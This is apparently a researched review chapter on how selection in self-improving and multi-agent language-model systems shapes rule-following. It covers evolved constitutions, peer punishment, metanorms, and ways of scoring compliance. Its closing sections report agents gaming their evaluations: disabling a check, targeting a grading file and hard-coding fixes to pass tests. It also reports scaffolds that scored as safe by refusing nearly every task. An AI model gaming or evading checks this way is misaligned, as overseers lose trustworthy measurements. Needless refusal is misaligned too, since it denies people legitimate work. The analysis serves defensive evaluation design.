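In Group-Evolving Agents, a program decides when agents share, while *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) let the agents decide. Each agent earned reward only for its own tasks. In every round, it could search for a better method, look at what another agent was using, or skip learning, and then it had to act. Thinking, learning and acting all used the same budget of tokens. This creates a social dilemma, because the agent that searches uses up tokens to find a method that every other agent can copy.

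In the first experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. A simple algorithm did better when it could observe its peers, so the information was useful. Three language models earned between 30 and 52 per cent less reward per token when they could observe peers, although only the largest drop, for GPT-OSS-20B, was statistically significant. In 93 per cent of the cases where GPT-OSS-20B agents copied an option, it was better than any they had found themselves. But the population tried far fewer options, and its total reward fell by 21 per cent. Forcing agents to search independently in some rounds increased the variety of options tried but didn't reliably make observation worthwhile, so too little searching can't fully explain the drop.

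In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised "skill files", written instructions that a model reads before a task. Each agent used its scores on training tasks to choose which files to keep in its own library, so selection acted on skill files according to individual results. Agents that could copy files scored 0.1 percentage points higher with one model and 1.0 higher with the other than agents that worked alone and used the same number of tokens. Neither difference was statistically significant, but one model, GPT-OSS-120B, used a third fewer tokens when it could copy, partly because an agent that copies a file doesn't have to test it.

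The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark that checks whether an answer meets several stated constraints. Agents earned their reward by meeting these constraints, so they had no reason to break them. The results show how well agents learned to follow instructions when rewarded for it, but not whether they would follow a rule that lowered their score.

Copying also made the agents more alike. By the end, the five skill files in a GPT-OSS-120B group descended from an average of one early revision, compared with nearly five when agents worked alone. For the other model, the average was 2.3 instead of five. Unrestricted copying across a whole population would soon remove most of the differences that selection between groups needs. Limiting copying to within each group would preserve more of those differences, and would also stop a revision that raises scores by breaking a rule from reaching every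 group at once.

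## Selecting the rules themselves, and the punishments that uphold them

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a reward network spread because all five players in a group used it and the program scored it on their total return. A developer can select a constitution (a written set of rules for language-model agents) in the same way, without having to change the agents. A program gives one constitution to a whole society of agents, scores the society, and builds the next round of constitutions from those whose societies scored well.

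### Searching for a constitution

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this with six copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B on a six-by-six grid. Three agents had to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three had to collect 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. On each of 40 turns, an agent took one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removed the agent that had deposited least, so only two could survive to the end.

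The fitness of a constitution was the stability score of the society that used it:

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*.

*P* is the share of the two projects that the agents completed, *V* the share of agents still alive, and *C* the amount of attacking and stealing, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative totals count as zero. Since at most a third of the agents survive, the highest possible score is 0.6.

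The search ran for 30 iterations and kept three separate populations of constitutions. One step went as follows.

1. The program picked a parent constitution, usually one with a high score.
2. A language model read the parent's rules, its score and its levels of productivity and conflict, and wrote a revised version.
3. The program ran two simulated societies under the new rules and averaged their scores.
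4. The new constitution entered the population if it improved on similar ones. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each population also spread to a neighbouring one.

The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first.

| Constitution | Stability score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
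| Sabotage and hoarding | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first requires an agent to immediately deposit any resource its team needs. Lower-priority rules require agents to head for whatever their team lacks most, to send a message only when they find a rich cluster of resources, and not to attack unless attacked. Agents with the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules spent many turns announcing where they were going. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules work better than abstract principles, partly because agents can predict what their team-mates will do without asking.

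The comparison with Claude's rules is weaker evidence for searching than it looks. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes only the game, including that it has no explicit winner. It omits the stability score, which the search received after every attempt. Searching also depended on luck. Three runs with a single population reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and in the worst run agents spent 65 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts.

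Following the evolved rules also required little sacrifice. The Overseer removed whoever had deposited least, so an agent that deposited promptly protected itself as well as helping its team. Selection at the level of the society had produced good instructions for a task in which the agents' interests mostly matched the group's. Testing compliance would require a rule that agents would gain by breaking.

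### Rules from a search and rules from a vote

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, studied a rule that an agent would gain by breaking unless enough other agents punished it for doing so. In their public goods game, each of six agents received ten tokens a round for 40 rounds and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by half and the agents split it equally. An agent could also spend up to three tokens a round on punishing another, and each token spent removed three from the target. Every ten rounds the Overseer removed the poorest agent.

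The researchers compared societies with no constitution, societies that wrote their own, and societies with an evolved one. Those that wrote their own started with a blank constitution, and every ten rounds each agent could propose two amendments, which all agents then voted on. The researchers ran the same comparison in an 80-turn version of the grid and in a market where agents traded goods to meet private goals. Each figure is the average stability score over ten runs.

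| Setting | No constitution | Rules agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The differences in trading are small enough to be due to chance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the two parties privately need, so no general rule helps much.

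The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three rules. Agents must contribute all ten tokens every round, spend one token on punishing a player who contributed less, and announce that they will contribute in full. Without punishment, a player who contributed nothing while the other five contributed everything would have earned 22.5 tokens a round instead of 15. Each punisher would have removed 3 tokens, so breaking the rule would have left that player better off only if at most two of the other five punished it. The agents hardly ever broke the rule. Their societies scored 0.472 on average, and a society in which everyone always contributes everything scores exactly 0.475 when the Overseer shrinks the group on schedule. However, the threat of punishment may have removed the gain from contributing less.

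The same obedience did harm when the researchers kept the constitution that the search had found at a multiplier of 1.5 but lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that ten contributed tokens became 7.5. Agents would now have been better off if nobody contributed, but they kept contributing. Their score barely changed, because it measures wealth relative to what full contribution would produce. The other societies' scores rose as they kept more of their tokens, and the evolved rules went from best to worst. Agents that voted on their own rules could see the multiplier and did better than agents with no rules at every setting.

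### Why the voters wrote no punishment rule

None of the thirty societies that voted on rules adopted one telling agents to punish each other at their own expense. But in 29 of the 30 runs, the adopted rules included penalties, such as a 5 per cent cut for contributing too little. The voters assumed that some authority would collect these penalties, though none existed. The penalties count against Niranjani and colleagues' explanation that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The voters seem to have been willing to punish as long as no member had to pay for it.

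Thirty is also a generous count, because only the ten public goods societies had an action for punishing, although agents on the grid could have used attacks as punishment. The two methods also started from different prompts. The model that revised the evolved constitutions was told that free-riding was each player's best response and that full contribution was best for the group, while the voters were asked what explained the eliminations.

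Agents punished each other even without a rule. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero for every public goods run, but their other figures contradict this. With a multiplier of 1, contributing only moves tokens between players, so *P* should always be 0.75, but it averaged 0.654 in societies with no constitution. Punishment would explain the missing wealth if these agents spent about 58 tokens per game on it. The same amount also accounts for how far their stability scores fall below 0.5*P* + 0.3*V*. By the same calculation, societies that voted spent about 11 tokens per game on punishment, and societies with the evolved rules spent almost none.

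The evolved punishment rule was hardly ever used. The threat of punishment may have kept agents contributing, or they may have obeyed the first rule because it was in their prompt. Running the societies again without the punishment rule would show which explanation is right.

### Selection changed the rules and left the agents alone

Both studies selected constitutions and kept the agents fixed. Every society in every round used the same model with the same weights, so the agents' readiness to obey their prompts did not change during the search. The Overseer removed agents, but no copies of the survivors replaced them, so the removals passed no traits on to later agents. Neither study can therefore show whether willingness to comply survives selection.

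A small change to the public goods experiment would test this. Each agent could keep notes that it rewrites between games, and a copy of the richest survivor and its notes could replace each agent the Overseer removes. If one agent's notes led it to ignore the constitution and few of the others punished it, it would become richer than they were and its notes would spread. Fewer and fewer agents could then follow the constitution, even though its wording stayed the same.

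Selecting constitutions does not always favour the whole society either, because a constitution can be scored for a single faction. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, evolved one constitution for three "cooperators" and another for three "free-riders" who shared a pool. After 30 generations both sides scored about 0.78, up from 0.37 for the cooperators and 0.18 for the free-riders. The researchers say the cooperators' punishments led the free-riders to contribute. But the free-riders' score rose when the pool was well used, fell when they free-rode, and did not depend on their private wealth, so it rewarded contributing whether or not anyone punished them. The final score of 0.78 is also close to the formula's maximum of 0.8.

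When the researchers scored the free-riders' constitution only on how badly the cooperators did, the cooperators stayed at about 0.20. Each result comes from a single run, although repeating the first experiment with three other multipliers gave nearly the same outcome.

### How punishment makes compliance pay

Punishment can make compliance profitable for the individual, in which case even selection on individual scores favours it. In the public goods game from the first section, breaking the rule "contribute" gains a player 1 − *k*/*n*. Suppose *s* other players punish a breaker and each removes *f* from its payoff. An agent that compares its options then does better by complying if

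*sf* > 1 − *k*/*n*.

With *k* = 2, the total fine has to exceed 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Under selection within a group, the fine has to be larger, because a breaker starts exactly 1 ahead of its group-mates and each punisher loses some amount *e* by punishing. Punishers therefore outscore the breaker only if *sf* > 1 + *e*.

The table shows a group of four with one rule-breaker, where a punisher gives up 0.2 of its own payoff to reduce the rule-breaker's by 0.6. If nobody broke the rule, everyone would earn 2.

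| Number of punishers | Breaker earns | Each punisher earns | Each follower who doesn't punish earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | (none) |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.5 | (none) | 1.5 |

With a single punisher, an agent that learns from its own payoff would still comply, since 1.9 is less than 2. But a selector that ranks the four players would copy the player who broke the rule.

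Breakers also have to be caught. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that harvest a shared stock under a limit set by the group. An agent's wealth changes each round by

harvest − consumption − *γ* (if it punished someone) − *β* (if someone punished it).

Each agent picks one peer at random and may inspect it, then punish it if it took too much. In a group of ten, even if every agent always inspects and always punishes, a violator has a 35 per cent chance of not being picked by anyone. To deter violations, the penalty *β* therefore has to be more than 1.5 times what the violator gains. If agents inspect half the time and punish half of the violations they find, it has to be about 4.5 times the gain. In a simulation with simple programmed agents, cooperation faded after the researchers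 switched punishment off at round 15.

### Who pays to punish?

In every row of the table with both kinds of follower, those who don't punish earn 0.2 more than those who do. Punishers provide a public good, so cooperators who don't punish can exploit them (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). Selection on individual scores removes the punishers first, then the other rule-followers.

This second dilemma is usually milder than the first. Contributing lowers an agent's score in every round, but punishing lowers it only when someone breaks the rule. If each agent in the group of four breaks it by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a punisher can expect to lose 0.006 a round. Contributing puts an agent 1 behind a breaker in its own group, a disadvantage more than 150 times as large. So where breaches are rare, fairly weak competition between groups could be enough to sustain punishment. But while nobody breaks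 the rule, punishers score the same as followers who don't punish, and they can disappear by drift with no visible effect until someone breaks the rule again.

Groups can also reduce the burden of punishing or reward punishers. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters collectively, which works if enough of them take part. Punishers may also be rewarded with a better reputation, since people place more trust in someone who has paid to punish a selfish stranger. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents chose to punish selfishness 64.8 per cent of the time when others could see their choice, and 48.9 per cent when it was private. However, the agents trusted punishers more only when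 the prompt told them to consider how their partner had behaved before.

### Metanorms

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups could solve the problem by also punishing members who fail to punish. He called this a metanorm. His model had 20 agents, each with a level of boldness, which set how readily it broke the rule, and a level of vengefulness, which set how readily it punished. An agent that broke the rule gained 3 points and took 1 from every other agent. If it was punished, it lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Agents with higher scores left more copies in the next generation.

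*Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* explains that the metanorm lets agents punish any other agent that sees a breach and doesn't punish it. The punisher again loses 2 points and the target loses 9. An agent that lets a breach pass avoids losing 2 points but risks losing 9, so punishing is the better choice if the risk is above 22 per cent. Metanorms can therefore sustain punishment where it is already common, but they can't start it where almost nobody punishes.

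A metanorm seems to need a further norm to uphold it, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this by having a single vengefulness trait govern both kinds of punishment, so an agent couldn't punish rule-breakers without also punishing those who let them off. *The evolution of metanorms* broadly supports his findings but reports that the two kinds of punishment don't have to be linked.

Other attempts to reproduce the model were less favourable. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters or altering arbitrary assumptions. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, reports that without metanorms his version usually settled at a low level of rule-breaking, though a mutation sometimes led every agent to break the rule. With metanorms, it reached a stable state of high vengefulness faster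 and more predictably. The safest conclusion for a developer is that metanorms can stabilise compliance under some conditions, but that a single short simulation won't show which ones.

### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

The condition *sf* > 1 − *k*/*n* compares the fine with what a breaker gains, but has no term for how much the rule benefits the group. If a group required each member to destroy half a unit every round, a fine of 0.6 would make obeying the better choice there too. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed more generally that once punishers are common and also punish those who fail to punish, almost any behaviour can become stable. Which behaviour a group ends up with depends largely on its history.

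The evolved constitution in the public goods game shows the danger. At a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroyed value, but the second rule would have called for punishing an agent that noticed this and stopped. Punishment can also hold together a group that harms outsiders. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one algorithm undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings, as the theory would suggest.

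This makes the level of selection more important. When punishment is effective, selection within a group favours whatever its members already enforce, so a newcomer who behaves differently does badly. Groups then stay different from one another for a long time, and competition between them can decide which rules spread. If each group is scored on its own output, the rules that spread will be those that raise it.

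### Practising on harmless berries

Agents have to learn to punish, and they get little practice with a rule that they seldom see anyone break. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this in a foraging game with reinforcement-learning agents. Some berries were poisonous, but the damage came later, so agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. When the poisonous berries were taboo, other agents punished anyone who ate them, and this immediate penalty taught agents to avoid the berries sooner than the delayed illness did.

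The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which gave agents one more way to incur a penalty. Yet agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and comply with taboos, and they did better overall in the middle stages of learning. Punishing someone for eating a forbidden berry is much the same skill whichever berry it is, and the arbitrary rule gave agents more opportunities to learn it. Köster and colleagues claim the benefit only for those middle stages, so it may matter little once agents have mastered the important rule.

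An earlier paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), gives a reason for such "silly rules" that doesn't involve learning a skill. It proves that if following these rules doesn't lower members' payoffs, groups with more of them earn higher payoffs. Before members rely on their group's important rules, they want to know whether the group will enforce them. If a serious breach comes up once in a hundred encounters and a trivial one every other time, members can learn much sooner from the trivial breaches whether anyone still enforces rules.

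Following and enforcing a silly rule uses tokens, so the assumption that such rules use no resources may not hold in a self-improvement loop. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, selection on token costs eliminated useful work. Under such selection, a silly rule would have to help agents enforce the important rules by enough to make up for the tokens it uses.

### How language models punish

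Language models often violate two of the theory's assumptions, that punishers target rule-breakers and that they stop when there is nothing left to correct. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a public goods game with groups of four agents, using open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. An agent could spend 1 point to remove 3 from another. This option lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the amount agents could give. In well-known experiments with people, it raises contributions.

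Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two models that never punished anyone. The correlation alone doesn't show which came first, since falling contributions could also provoke more punishment. But these groups had little free-riding to correct. Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in only one of eleven models and rose in seven, whereas among people they usually decline. Fines in such a group mostly take wealth from agents that were already contributing.

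The result also bears on the objection that language models only replay experiments from their training data. A model that did so here should have contributed more when punishment was available. Larger and newer models may behave differently, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Bin Tareaf lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points just by listing the two actions in the opposite order.

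In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models of several sizes played a similar game, and some mainly punished high contributors. The largest model mentioned, with 32 billion parameters, leaned towards punishing low contributors, but there was no steady trend with size. Fining contributors reduces the payoff for complying, which makes the rule harder to sustain than if nobody punished at all.

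Anagnou and Salge report a similar contrast from an extra experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, who added costly punishment to their donor game. Claude agents punished sparingly and ended somewhat richer, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

Metanorms can also appear among language models, and can lead agents to punish those who enforce a rule. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) adapted Axelrod's game so that agents discussed their strategies in words. According to Anagnou and Salge, agents in some runs came to punish those who let cheats off. But when the researchers prompted agents to start out very bold and very vengeful, two runs in ten ended with nearly every agent cheating and with agents punishing those who punished cheats. The researchers think the other agents saw punishing cheats as disrupting order. Boyd and Richerson's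 result would predict this, because a group can enforce a rule against enforcement as firmly as any other rule.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better member of such a group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated far less in a public goods game than some models that answer without extended reasoning. An agent that works out its own best response will also realize that it can leave the punishing to others.

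### Making a norm and enforcing it together

Gupta and colleagues also built a version of their shared-stock simulation for language models, in which agents make the rule and enforce it. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in a sentence or so. The agents vote, and the winning text goes into everyone's prompt for the next round. Agents also read about the recent actions and results of a few peers. They can imitate whoever is doing well, or give up some of their own payoff to punish someone. Nobody tells them how their harvests translate into long-run payoffs, which makes it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer.

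Gupta and colleagues find that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation in several models, but that models differ systematically in how well they sustain it. They chose voting partly because it requires only two model calls per agent per round, whereas a discussion would take many more.

The agents that vote for a norm can also pay to punish violators, as in Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game. Enforcement depends on how the norm is worded. The programmed agents compare a peer's harvest with a number, while the language models judge for themselves whether a peer has violated a norm written as a sentence. If the norm is "harvest responsibly", an agent that takes too much can plausibly claim to have complied, and two punishers may disagree about whom to fine.

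Selection also works against the community in this simulation, since agents learn from peers with high individual payoffs. An agent that exceeds the limit without being caught looks successful and attracts imitators. The norm survives only if violators are fined often enough to look unsuccessful. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, draw the same lesson from older models, in which violators take over unless the population retains enough punishers. They also describe an alternative that burdens the enforcer less, in which agents refuse to help those with a bad record, as in the donor game.

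A sanction can also change what agents write without changing what they do. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may apologise and promise to improve, then carry on as before. If punishers read the apology and stop, the agent has escaped punishment without complying, and other agents can copy it. Anagnou and Salge therefore recommend measuring compliance only by actions. They also suggest removing the means of punishment to see whether the behaviour disappears, as it did among Gupta and colleagues' programmed agents. If agents still comply, punishment wasn't sustaining their compliance at that point, though they may have learned the behaviour from earlier punishment.

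## Scoring compliance as part of fitness

Punishment by peers works only if agents notice violations and are willing to accept a loss to punish them. A developer who controls which agents are copied can instead measure compliance and count it towards fitness, so that agents who lose task score by following a rule can make up for it with a higher compliance score. An agent can then raise its fitness by complying more, but also by appearing more compliant to whatever does the measuring.

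### Weighted sums, gates and Pareto selection

A developer can combine the two scores in several ways.

- A weighted sum adds them, for instance half the task score plus half the compliance score, and the developer copies the candidates with the highest totals.
- A pass/fail gate removes every candidate below a minimum compliance score, and the developer ranks the rest on task score alone. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes something like this, with safety evaluations that validate each agent before it can produce the next version, but doesn't test it.
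- Pareto selection keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one.

In the example below, the weighted sum gives the two scores equal weight, the gate requires a compliance score of 60, and the developer copies two candidates under each of these methods.

| Candidate | Task score | Compliance score | Weighted sum | Gate | Pareto selection |
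|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | Dropped (65) | Dropped | Kept |
| B | 65 | 70 | Copied (67.5) | Copied | Kept |
| C | 60 | 65 | Dropped (62.5) | Copied | Dropped |
| D | 50 | 95 | Copied (72.5) | Dropped | Kept |
| E | 10 | 100 | Dropped (55) | Dropped | Kept |

The weighted sum depends heavily on the weights. If the task score counts for 70 per cent, A comes first with 75, although it breaks the rules most. B can't come first under any weights, because either A or D always has a higher total.

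The gate copies C, even though B is better on both scores, and drops D despite its excellent compliance. Compliance above the minimum does not improve a candidate's chance of being copied.

Pareto selection drops only C. It keeps A, which often breaks the rules, and E, which might comply by refusing almost every task. It therefore preserves the developer's options but doesn't by itself push the population towards compliance.

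### What happens when safety counts

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) applied Pareto selection to scaffolds, programs that define several agents and how they work together. It scored each scaffold as a whole, so the level of selection was the team. The search started from seven hand-designed scaffolds and ran for 20 generations. In each generation, a language model wrote ten new scaffolds by altering an existing one or combining two. The search scored each new scaffold on a capability benchmark and on how safely it answered 100 harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences. It then grouped scaffolds with similar code and chose parents from each group's Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other in the group beat on one score without doing worse on the other.

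Rosser and Foerster ran the search separately for three capability benchmarks. The table shows the scores, in per cent, of the scaffold they chose from each run. The seven hand-designed scaffolds all scored between 85 and 87 on helpfulness, and the safest of them scored 40.8 on safety.

| Capability benchmark | Best hand-designed scaffold | Chosen scaffold | Its safety | Its helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
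| DROP (reading) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4 per cent, the mean of gains of 111, 107 and 21 per cent over the safest hand-designed scaffold. The baseline is uncertain, because one hand-designed scaffold scored 18 per cent in this experiment but the equivalent of 54 per cent in another experiment in the same study. Measured against 54, the average gain would be about 37 per cent. They also say that capability held steady or improved, but the scaffold chosen for reading scored 16 points below the best hand-designed one. The 21 per cent gain they highlight on GPQA came from a different scaffold, whose helpfulness was only 57.6.

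Some scaffolds, like candidate E, scored well on safety by refusing to answer. The safest scaffold from the GPQA run scored 95.2 on safety but only 49.6 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found scaffolds that apologised and declined any question outside their subject, and they excluded such scaffolds from the final choice.

When Rosser and Foerster selected on capability alone, the best scaffolds scored 39, 58 and 44 per cent on safety, compared with 18 to 56 per cent for three hand-designed ones. Ignoring safety therefore didn't consistently make it worse. Agents that rewrite themselves have shown greater losses of safety than this, perhaps because Rosser and Foerster's search was short and changed only the scaffold.

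Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, found a similar pattern in software. Their agents repaired code in real C and C++ projects. A repair counted as functional if it passed the project's tests and as secure if it stopped a known attack. Evolving the agent's harness for function alone raised the share of functional repairs from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent, but the share of secure repairs only from 56.7 to 60.0 per cent. On tasks with unfamiliar types of crash, the secure share fell from 46.7 to 43.3 per cent, a difference of one task in 30. On a second benchmark, in which agents wrote web applications, the secure share fell from 46.4 to 39.3 per cent, or two tasks in 28.

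Searching for function and security together found a harness that scored 13.3 points higher on function and 20.0 points higher on security than the starting one. But those gains were measured on the tasks that guided the search, and the function gain assumes a starting score of 56.7. Elsewhere the study reports 66.7 for the unmodified harness on the same tasks, which would reduce the gain to 3.3 points. On new tasks with familiar types of crash, the best harnesses from this run scored either 63.3 on both measures or 60.0 on function and 66.7 on security. The unmodified harness scored 73.3 on function and 66.7 on security on those tasks. The run therefore shows that a search can improve both scores on the tasks it uses, but not that the improvement carries over to new tasks.

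The full version of Harmony Harness, which keeps general tools separate from those made for one benchmark and plans a workflow for each task, did carry over to unfamiliar types of crash. On these, it produced code that was both functional and secure 66.7 per cent of the time, up from 36.7 per cent.

### How the selection rule affects the result

Yu and colleagues also compared selection rules while keeping the other features of the full version. Their own rule, Tchebycheff selection, calculates how far each candidate falls short of the best score seen so far on each measure, then ranks candidates by their larger shortfall, smallest first. In the example above, the best scores are 90 and 100. B falls short by 25 and 30, so its larger shortfall is 30, compared with 60 for A, 35 for C, 40 for D and 80 for E. B therefore ranks first, which it could not do under any weighted sum. Yu and colleagues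 run several versions of this rule side by side, each with different weights on the two shortfalls.

| Selection rule | Functional | Secure | Both on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Function only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Minimum security requirement | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
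| Tchebycheff | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

As the gate example would suggest, the minimum requirement did little for security, because once a harness met it, further improvements in security no longer helped that harness. Tchebycheff selection did best because, according to Yu and colleagues, it keeps favoring improvement in whichever score is further behind. But in the last column it beat the weighted sum by only two tasks in 30, again measured on the tasks used for the search.

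The last column matters because separate averages can hide how often an agent breaks rules to get its work done. An agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks and complies on 70 per cent may do both on anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. At the low end, it breaks the rule on 30 of every 70 tasks it completes. Selection for security alone produced a milder version of this problem, because some of the extra secure code didn't work.

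### Leaving the final choice until after the search

A developer may not know in advance how much task performance to give up for compliance. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the search from the choice of what to deploy. For each request, the agent makes an initial attempt and then six more under revised instructions. The program scores every attempt on task performance, the quality of the steps taken, and the risk that untrusted text influenced the agent. It keeps the attempts that no other beats and picks one parent for each score from among them. It applies a deployment rule only at the end. The rule discards any attempt that did worse than the first on task or safety, then ranks the rest by quality of steps, safety and task performance, in that order.

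These are the results for one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, on 180 travel-planning requests:

| Method | Task score | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Initial attempt only | 0.748 | 0.304 |
| Search with an equally weighted sum | 0.792 | 0.207 |
| MOAE, choosing the best task score | 0.871 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, choosing the lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.063 |
| MOAE, using the deployment rule | 0.844 | 0.208 |

All three MOAE rows come from the same search, whereas a developer using a weighted sum would generally have to search again after changing the weights. However, MOAE's advantage varied between models. With Qwen3, the weighted sum had a slightly lower risk than MOAE's deployment rule (0.391 against 0.400). Jiang and colleagues also tested only one set of weights. Dropping the archive of unbeaten attempts modestly lowered both the improvement in task score, from 0.096 to 0.087, and the reduction in risk,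 from 0.096 to 0.079.

MOAE starts over with each request, so it provides no evidence about whether compliance lasts over many generations. In a loop that carries agents forward, a rule-breaker like A could have descendants if it were kept in the archive. Strict selection at the end would then have to detect every trait they inherited from it.

### Selection acts on the measured score

A fitness function can include only measured compliance. Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's score by *g*, a check catches the breach with probability *d*, and the penalty for being caught is *L*. On average, breaking the rule changes the score by

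*g* − *dL*,

so selection on average scores favours breaking it when *g* > *dL*. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the check has to catch more than a quarter of breaches.

Selection can also act on *d*. If the check catches half of an agent's breaches, the agent loses 10 points on average by breaking the rule. A variant that stops breaking the rule recovers those 10 points. A variant that keeps breaking it but is caught only 10 per cent of the time ends up 6 points ahead of an honest agent. With a penalty of 200, that variant would lose 10 points, but it would be 6 points ahead again if its detection rate fell to 2 per cent. A larger penalty deters breaches at a given rate of detection, but it also makes each reduction in that rate worth more.

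A gate must catch an even larger share of rule-breakers if the developer copies only the top few candidates. Suppose half the candidates break the rule, and those that get past the gate outscore every rule-follower on the task. If the gate catches half of the rule-breakers, the rest make up a quarter of all candidates. A developer who copies the top quarter would then copy only rule-breakers. The rule-breakers' share of the next round falls below half only if the gate catches more than 75 per cent of them. In general, under these assumptions, a gate reduces rule-breaking only if the proportion of rule-breakers it misses is smaller than the proportion of candidates the developer copies. A developer who copies the top 1 per cent would need a gate that catches more than 99 per cent of rule-breakers.

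The Darwin Gödel Machine is a real case of selection favouring lower detection. In the side experiment on invented tool calls, the agent with the perfect score had disabled the check instead of fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that it got there after only two modifications, while the honest partial fix came from a line of agents that tried several approaches. A search may find the cheat first because it takes fewer steps. Running the same check more often wouldn't have helped, because the change disabled it on every run.

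### Four ways to protect the score

Zhang and colleagues had already tried hiding the checking code from agents while they modified themselves, but one agent still defeated the check. Cheating was more frequent when the code was visible, though the study gives no counts. Hiding a test makes it harder for an agent to work out how to cheat, but selection can still spread cheating that no agent worked out, because the loop copies any change that happens to get past the test.

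Hidden tasks expose cheating better than they prevent it. Yu and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that combined function and security into one score. Security rose by 20 points on the tasks used for the search but did not improve on unfamiliar types of crash. Some of the agents had hard-coded fixes that assumed every bug was of a kind common in the search tasks. By contrast, the full Harmony Harness kept 55 per cent of its security gain on the unfamiliar types.

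Evaluators that agents can't edit are necessary but not sufficient. When Yu and colleagues removed their protections, an agent immediately targeted the grading file, and the run's reported scores were 100 per cent on every measure. With the protections restored, a different variant had the same reported scores, although its code was not secure. That variant's improver could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any change that didn't lower the functional score. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to this acceptance rule, because it relied on the same tasks the improver was working on.

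*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise places its safeguards, including a scan of test runs for cheating, where the agent can't modify them, and recommends that people review the evolved code before using it. Zhang and colleagues suggest including an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. In their experiment, though, the cheating agent didn't have to edit the evaluator, because it controlled the logs that the evaluator read. The evaluator's evidence also has to come from outside the agent, for instance from a tool server that keeps its own record of calls.

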